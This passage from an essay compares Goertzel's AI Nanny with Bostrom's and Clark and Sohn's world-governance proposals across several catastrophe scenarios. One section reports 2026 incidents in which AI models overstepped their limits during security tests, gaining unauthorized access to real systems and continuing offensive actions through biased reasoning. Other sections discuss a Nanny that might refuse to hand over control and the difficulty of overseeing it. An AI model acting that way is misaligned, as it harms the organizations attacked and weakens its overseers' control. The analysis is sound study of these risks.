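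If governments could agree on a Nanny, they might not need one as powerful as Goertzel's. Turchin and colleagues describe four levels:

| Level | What it would be |
|---|---|
| 1 | A surveillance network with little intelligence, which enforces a ban on self-improving AI |
| 2 | A large international AI that relies on stored knowledge more than on general reasoning, or perhaps a computer copy of a human mind acting as "AI king" |
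| 3 | "AI police", a network of specialized AIs that watch for dangerous systems |
| 4 | Goertzel's highly intelligent Nanny |

They think the fourth level brings the same control problems as any other powerful AI. A weaker system might be capable enough to police research while people could still control it. This compromise is a reasonable response to Muehlhauser and Salamon, because a surveillance network that enforces one ban needs much less judgement than a machine that runs the world. Such a network works only while dangerous AI projects are easy to recognize, for instance because they need huge numbers of chips.

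Turchin and colleagues also suggest building the Nanny from many opaque neural networks, so that it could not easily improve itself. This opacity would also make it harder for humans to inspect. They also worried that the opportunity for one large international project might already be disappearing, because so many companies had their own projects and so much research was public. That worry seems stronger now than in 2019.

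### Whether it would hand over control

Goertzel thought the common assumption that a powerful ruler will refuse to step down came from human psychology and did not apply to a machine. He argued that evolution gave people a taste for power, while an AI designed to pursue certain goals has no automatic reason to replace them with selfish ones.

An AI Nanny could fail to hand over control even if it weren't selfish, because its instructions conflict. It must stop people from developing technologies that threaten its work, but it must also give way to a more intelligent AI. As jimrandomh pointed out, that successor would itself be a threatening technology, and people would have to do research and build prototypes before it could take over. Carl Shulman suggested that the Nanny should probably block only unauthorized or unsupervised work. That resolves the contradiction in principle, but the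 Nanny would then decide whether to approve research on its own replacement. If it judged every candidate too dangerous, nobody could easily tell whether it was right.

The opposite failure is also possible, because the mandate as Goertzel worded it requires the successor to be more intelligent but does not require it to be safe. A Nanny that followed this literally might hand the world to a dangerous machine because the deadline had arrived. The words "within 200 years" also seem to allow an early handover, although Goertzel said elsewhere that people would have to wait for the full term. Such wording would be harder to correct than in an ordinary treaty, because the Nanny would already be enforcing it by the time somebody noticed the problem.

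Even a successful handover would not return power to people, since the Nanny would pass control to another AI.

People might also choose to keep the Nanny. Richard Kennaway, another commenter on Althaus's post, compared it to British income tax, which Parliament introduced as a temporary measure in 1842 and still renews every year. Parliament can at least decide not to renew the tax. Goertzel considered the possibility that somebody would discover a fatal flaw just after the Nanny started, too late to undo the mistake, and his entire reply was "Oops." A permanent tyranny could begin this way without anyone intending it.

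### Goertzel's later views

Goertzel soon put more emphasis on other approaches. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought it unlikely that anyone could guarantee that an advanced AGI would be friendly to humans. But they denied that the only choices were to restrict AGI development or pursue it recklessly.

By 2026 Goertzel wanted AI development to go faster. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, an interview with Shapira, he aligned himself with d/acc, the movement Buterin started, and favoured many independent AI systems over a few controlled by governments or large companies. He said a benevolent, democratic world government that set the pace of AI was a pleasant idea for science fiction. He saw no political way to create one in the next few years, which removes the cooperative route to an AI Nanny, at least for now.

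He also doubted that anyone could keep a very powerful AI on a fixed course. He expected somebody would connect it to something else, and the combined system would then grow and change. That expectation is hard to reconcile with an AI Nanny that stays almost the same for 200 years.

He told Shapira that his mathematical work had convinced him that a superintelligence with good goals could probably keep them while it rewrote itself. He could not show the same for a system only just at the human level, which is less able to predict the effects of changing itself. This suggests that a system only slightly above the human level, where he wanted to hold the Nanny, might have trouble making even modest changes safely. It does not directly refute his fourth premise, because the Nanny would avoid rapid self-modification. His team's experimental agent, which can rewrite its own code, has sometimes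 disabled itself by accident, so it now tests changes on a copy first.

Goertzel told Shapira that he worried most about the period between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence. A Nanny would deliberately extend that period by up to two centuries. But he worried mainly that rival leaders would use such systems against one another, which a working Nanny would prevent.

### How well AI systems kept within limits in 2026

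Nobody has built a Nanny, but there is now some evidence about whether capable AI systems stay within the limits of an assigned task. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic later found a fourth case and published a fuller assessment in September. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which a model took unauthorized actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

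Anthropic's September assessment identified biased reasoning, in which models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. The most worrying model, Claude Mythos 5, continued to take offensive actions when researchers reran the case with clearer signs that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped as soon as it recognized its mistake, but it continued in most of the reruns, so stopping the first time may have been luck.

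Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the assigned exercise. This fits Goertzel's view that machines won't necessarily develop a human desire for power. But it also shows that a system can do serious harm while pursuing only the goal people gave it. A Nanny ordered to end scarcity and stop dangerous technology could be just as reckless, and it would have much more power.

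Biased reasoning is an even more direct problem for his design, because the Nanny is supposed to consider fairly whether it has misread its goals. People would also struggle to check whether it had done so. In July, Anthropic accepted the models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation, but in September it said it should not have relied on those statements alone. More encouragingly, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with an attack much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorized.

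Newer models also did better. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was cautious about applying these figures to the real world because the models said, this time correctly, that they were in a simulation.

These were unusual conditions. The testers had asked the models to hack, had removed the safeguards that protect ordinary users and had not said which systems were off limits. Each run took between 10 and 34 hours, whereas a Nanny would have to behave well for generations. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only the four incidents at this level of severity, but a failure rate can't be calculated from those figures because the model probably had no opportunity to do anything similar in most of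 the transcripts.

Even a very low failure rate could be too high for a Nanny. If it made a million important decisions a day and one in a billion was reckless, it would make about 73 reckless decisions in 200 years.

Good behaviour by present models would therefore be weak evidence that a Nanny was safe. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, made a related point in a June 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. According to Reed, Irving thinks that AI companies' safety plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence that they will still work once AI exceeds human level. A Nanny would have to exceed that level to do its job. Bad behaviour is somewhat more informative, because the Nanny's builders would have to show that they had removed the fault and that their tests would reveal it if it came back. Anthropic's pre-release tests had given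 no warning of misconduct this severe.

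## The three designs tested on the same cases

A guardian strong enough to stop every rival would be the world's highest decision-maker, whether it was a machine, a government or an alliance. Bostrom calls a world order with one such decision-maker a "singleton". In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he writes that it can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

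The term covers much more than world government. A democratic world republic would count, as would a world dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that spread everywhere because its followers favoured one another. All these arrangements could solve global coordination problems, and Bostrom later called this ability effective global governance.

Goertzel's AI Nanny is the clearest singleton of the three designs. The singleton would continue after the Nanny retired, because another AI would take over.

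Clark and Sohn's reformed United Nations would be supreme only on war and weapons. It would have the only army, and no member could leave. But its Assembly could not regulate trade or immigration, as Van Slyck explains in *Peace* (1963), a guide for American discussion groups. The organization's revenue could not exceed 2 or 3 per cent of world output, depending on the version of the plan. It would therefore have the supremacy in Bostrom's definition, but not most of the control over taxes and territory.

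The stabilized world in Bostrom's 2019 paper might or might not meet that definition, because its authority would not need control over taxes. Bostrom and van der Merwe still call that world a singleton in their 2021 essay. The term fits if what matters is the ability to solve coordination problems, but it makes a limited authority sound more like a complete government than it has to be.

In 2005 Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, because people have organized themselves on ever larger scales, from hunter-gatherer bands to states and international bodies. If he is right, people may have more influence over the kind of singleton that forms than over whether one forms. But the trend is less steady than he suggests. The United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today, largely because empires broke up.

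### The designs side by side

Clark and Sohn represent the postwar planners in this table because their plan was the most detailed.

| | Bostrom's stabilized world | Clark and Sohn's authority | Goertzel's AI Nanny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger it addresses | Any technology that would devastate civilization by default | War between states | Dangerous technology and a premature singularity |
| Whom it watches | Everyone, if a weapon is easy enough to make; otherwise mainly states | Governments, armed forces and weapons plants | Everyone |
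| Who holds force | Unspecified: perhaps a world body or a dominant state | A United Nations force with nuclear weapons in reserve | The Nanny, through its robots |
| Limits on power | Only acts that nearly everyone condemns, and disputes that could devastate civilization | A charter, a bill of rights, courts and a cap on revenue | Its programmed goals, including a strong inhibition against acts that a strong majority would oppose |
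| Source of consent | None required | Ratification by five-sixths of countries, including the 12 most populous | None required, though governments might cooperate to build it |
| End date | None | None, and no right to leave | Within 200 years |
| If the guardian errs or someone captures it | Depends on the institution; several independent parties might have to approve surveillance | The elected assembly could dismiss the executive, but no army could resist a rebellious world force | It should listen to objections, but nobody could make it change |

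Bostrom's column is vague because he names capacities without designing an institution. That is reasonable in a conditional argument, but it also makes his position easier to defend than Clark and Sohn's charter, where critics can point to particular clauses that might go wrong.

Capture would probably be worst in the Nanny's case. In a note, Bostrom describes a special Type-2a vulnerability in which rulers kill a large share of their own people to keep power or gain resources. At present this would usually cause revolts and ruin the economy. A centralized AI police force could suppress the revolts and robots could replace the workers, and anyone who captured the Nanny would have both. Bostrom adds that rulers with these technologies would often have less reason to kill, since they would already be secure and automation would have made their countries rich.

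### An easily made pathogen

If anyone could make a pathogen in a kitchen and kill billions of people with it, Clark and Sohn's inspectors would miss the attacker because they would be looking at armies and weapons plants. World courts could try individuals, but only after the release, and the threat of a trial would not deter someone willing to die.

The plan could even hinder preventive policing, because it would allow no country more than 500,000 police. If Bostrom's Panopticon raised one alarm per person per month, China would need about 1.5 million monitoring officers, three times its limit for all police. Bostrom concedes in a note that either of his remedies could undermine the other, for instance if global coordination made extremely effective national policing less likely. A disarmament treaty with a strict limit on police could have that effect.

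Bostrom's combination of policing and global governance fits this case best, since he had this kind of weapon in mind. Its weakness is that it requires all 195 countries to have adequate systems, and they probably won't all have one even if each has a 99 per cent chance of it.

The Nanny would replace those 195 systems with one. If it were as good as a single national system in this example, the chance of adequate protection would be 99 per cent. An attacker who found a blind spot could use it anywhere, but with a pathogen like this, that is no worse than finding one badly policed country. The Nanny is therefore the best of the three designs for this case, provided somebody can build it safely, which nobody yet knows how to do.

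### A safe first strike

Clark and Sohn's plan should do best when two nuclear powers each have a reason to strike first, because it was meant to prevent war between states. After complete disarmament nobody could strike, unless a government had hidden some bombs. Sohn thought inspectors could control future weapons production, "but you can't inspect the past", according to The Harvard Crimson's *U.N. Police Force With Atom Power Favored by Sohn* (1955). He therefore wanted a United Nations police force with enough atomic weapons to counterbalance any that the great powers had hidden.

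Such a reserve can deter a cheat only if it would survive an attack. In Bostrom's scenario, warheads are fragile and launches are undetectable, so a government with 20 hidden bombs might destroy the whole reserve if it knew where the weapons were. The world force would not know where to find any bombs the government had left. The nuclear "buffer" that Bostrom suggests for a global institution has the same weakness. The institution could hide its weapons too, but outsiders would then struggle to check that nobody was misusing them.

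Disarmament under Clark and Sohn's plan would also take 12 years, including the two years of preparation. If the risk of a first strike stayed at 5 per cent a year, the chance of war in that time would be about 46 per cent. The risk might fall as governments came to trust the inspectors, or rise because each hidden bomb would give its owner a greater advantage as other countries disarmed.

Bostrom calls the solution "trivial" once effective global governance exists, but such governance is hard to create while each side has a reason to strike.

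Goertzel's list of goals for the Nanny does not mention war. But a machine ordered to abolish involuntary death would have a good reason to disarm everyone, and it might have enough robots to do so. Before the machine was running, however, the project to build it could provoke a nuclear attack, as Turchin and colleagues warned.

### Severe global warming

In "worse global warming", ordinary driving and heating would warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees. Bostrom admits that civilization could probably never have arisen on a planet so sensitive to carbon dioxide, because the ancient atmosphere contained far more carbon dioxide than it does today. He suggests a less remote version involving chlorofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Industry might have found far more uses for them, and dramatic warming might have come only after a long delay.

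Effective global governance could handle either version by setting a limit for each country and leaving governments to enforce it. But it would have to act before the delayed warming became obvious, when governments would be least willing to accept its orders.

Clark and Sohn's authority would have no general power over emissions. Its development agency could pay for clean energy in poor countries, but it could not order a rich country to burn less coal. The plan could still limit emissions indirectly, through a World Equity Tribunal. Joseph Baratta, writing for the World Federalist Movement – Canada, describes it as a body of 15 people, elected for life, that would recommend solutions to political disputes. A recommendation would become binding if four-fifths of the Assembly accepted it. The tribunal could act only on disputes that endangered peace, so it could propose limits on emissions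 if a flooded country came close to war with a large polluter. But this would give the countries that suffered most a reason to threaten war.

The Nanny might invent cheap clean energy, which would be the best outcome under any of the designs. If it could not, its respect for majorities would become a problem, because almost everyone in this scenario benefits from burning fuel. If 70 per cent of people opposed giving up their cars, and two-thirds counted as a strong majority, the Nanny would be strongly inhibited from forcing them to. People might accept a rule that bound everyone equally even though they would not stop driving while others continued, but Goertzel does not explain how the machine should choose between those two preferences. The Nanny's duty to end scarcity could also lead it to produce more energy before anyone noticed the warming.

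### An accident nobody foresaw

In "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment destroys the planet although everyone responsible for it believes it is safe. Clark and Sohn's Assembly could make laws about nuclear energy and outer space as part of disarmament, but inspectors looking for weapons would have no reason to stop an ordinary particle accelerator.

A single authority would do more good if experts disagreed about the danger. Suppose ten countries could each run the experiment, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one went ahead would be about 65 per cent. If one world body with the same chance of error decided for everyone, the risk would be 10 per cent. But if the danger were so well hidden that every reviewer missed it, as in a true Type-0 case, the world body would approve the experiment too.

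The Nanny has the best chance of noticing a mistake that people had missed, because it would be more intelligent than they are. But it would also be a new technology with risks that its makers might not understand, so it could cause the accident itself.

Bostrom's remedies have a similar problem. He counts institutional designs as technologies, so a world authority or a surveillance system is also a ball from the urn. If its founders cooperated well and thought it was safe, but it then devastated civilization, it would fit his description of a Type-0 vulnerability.

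### Whether Bostrom revives the postwar argument

Bostrom's reasoning about states is very close to that of the postwar planners. In 1945 Russell concluded from the existence of a terrible weapon that some authority had to be able to overrule governments, and Bostrom argues the same way, though conditionally. Like Clark and Sohn, he would limit the authority to the gravest dangers, and he considers giving it a nuclear reserve. Sohn's remark about inspecting the past resembles Bostrom's observation that people cannot un-invent a technology. Both men wanted a standing authority because a ban could not make the danger disappear.

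The largest difference is that Bostrom addresses lawlessness among individuals as well as among states. Baratta writes that ordinary police powers would be enough under Clark and Sohn's plan, which has no equivalent of Bostrom's Panopticon.

Bostrom also drops the requirement of consent, at least in the hypothesis itself. This differs from the postwar plans, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. Van Slyck reports that Clark and Sohn's charter would have taken effect once five-sixths of countries, including the 12 most populous, had ratified it. The rest would have had to obey the disarmament rules anyway. With today's 195 countries, 163 could bind the other 32. Britain, France, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons but are not among the 12 most populous countries, so the authority could begin without their agreement and then have to disarm them.

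The two arguments also rest on different evidence. The postwar planners had seen what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima, and they knew which materials were needed to build one. Bostrom uses nuclear weapons as an example, but most of his case concerns technologies that nobody has invented. His premise is therefore harder to confirm, and it is harder to set limits on the authority he proposes.

He pays little attention to the earlier plans. In the 2019 paper he mentions that many atomic scientists favoured international control, and he names the Baruch Plan only in a note. In 2005 he called the League of Nations and the United Nations the most ambitious attempts so far at limited forms of world government, and noted that both grew out of world wars.

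Nobody seems to have argued in detail for or against the idea that Bostrom revives the postwar case. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose research centre was part of Bostrom's institute when his paper appeared, come closest, but they compare the Baruch Plan mainly with the problem of governing AI. Craig and Deudney have revived the older argument more directly, by returning to nuclear weapons. "Revival" therefore fairly describes Bostrom's case for global governance, but not his case for preventive policing.

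### Whether narrow powers can stay narrow

The planners of 1946 had good reason to think they could keep an authority narrow, because every atomic bomb needed uranium or thorium as a starting material. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan, officially titled *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), has a chapter called "The Problem Has Definable Boundaries" and another that separates "safe" from "dangerous" activities. The boundary was imperfect, since the planners were wrong to think they could make reactor fuel useless for bombs. But a mine or an enrichment plant was still easy to tell apart from a place with no role in making bombs, such as a school.

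Nobody could draw such a boundary around a weapon that people might make in any laboratory or home. The authority's reach could expand enormously without any change in its purpose. Suppose inspectors looked only for pathogens and spent one hour a year in each of the world's roughly two billion homes. At 2,000 working hours a year each, this would take a million full-time inspectors, which is more than Clark and Sohn's largest standing army. A person could still make the pathogen between visits, so the authority would soon want to install cameras in homes.

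Bostrom's wording leaves room for this kind of growth. He says the hypothesis supports other ways of strengthening governments only insofar as they help create the capacity to stop catastrophic acts, but many measures could meet that condition. Officials could use it to justify restricting encryption, licensing scientists or censoring technical instructions, and each measure might be a sensible response to some possible black ball.

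The United Nations has had trouble with a limit that looks much simpler. Its Charter forbids it to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except when it is enforcing peace. Van Slyck pointed out that by 1963 neither the League in 26 years nor the United Nations in 18 had settled what that phrase meant. France insisted that the Algerian war was an internal matter even after it had led to armed incidents on the borders with Morocco and Tunisia.

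The United Nations mission in the Congo shows how much a mandate can change. In August 1960 the Security Council declared that UN troops would not influence any internal conflict, but by January 1963 they had ended the secession of Katanga province by force. Van Slyck notes that the Secretary-General, U Thant, ordered full-scale action only when he had open support from the United States and at least tacit support from the Soviet Union. The great powers' attitudes therefore limited the mission more than its original instructions did. A world authority with the only army would not need the great powers' support.

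Some growth in the authority's powers would have been deliberate. Baratta calls Clark and Sohn's plan minimalist, but says they made their charter easier to amend to allow for that growth.

Bostrom warned in 2005 against assuming that every singleton would behave like a large bureaucracy, micromanaging people and expanding its powers. A superintelligent machine might enforce a few background conditions so discreetly that people hardly noticed it. Software might keep to a narrow task more strictly than officials would. But Goertzel's Nanny would have a broad task, and people would find it hard to check a machine they hardly noticed.

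A mandate is easier to keep narrow if it lists specific items, as the Montreal Protocol does. The protocol's members can tighten the limits on listed chemicals by majority vote, but adding a chemical requires an amendment that binds only the countries that ratify it. States could give a world authority a similar list of dangerous materials and machines, and require new consent for each addition. This would limit the authority's powers well, but it would be far too slow for a discovery that left only days to respond. If the authority could add items itself, it could act in time, but its own judgement would then be the main limit on what it controlled.
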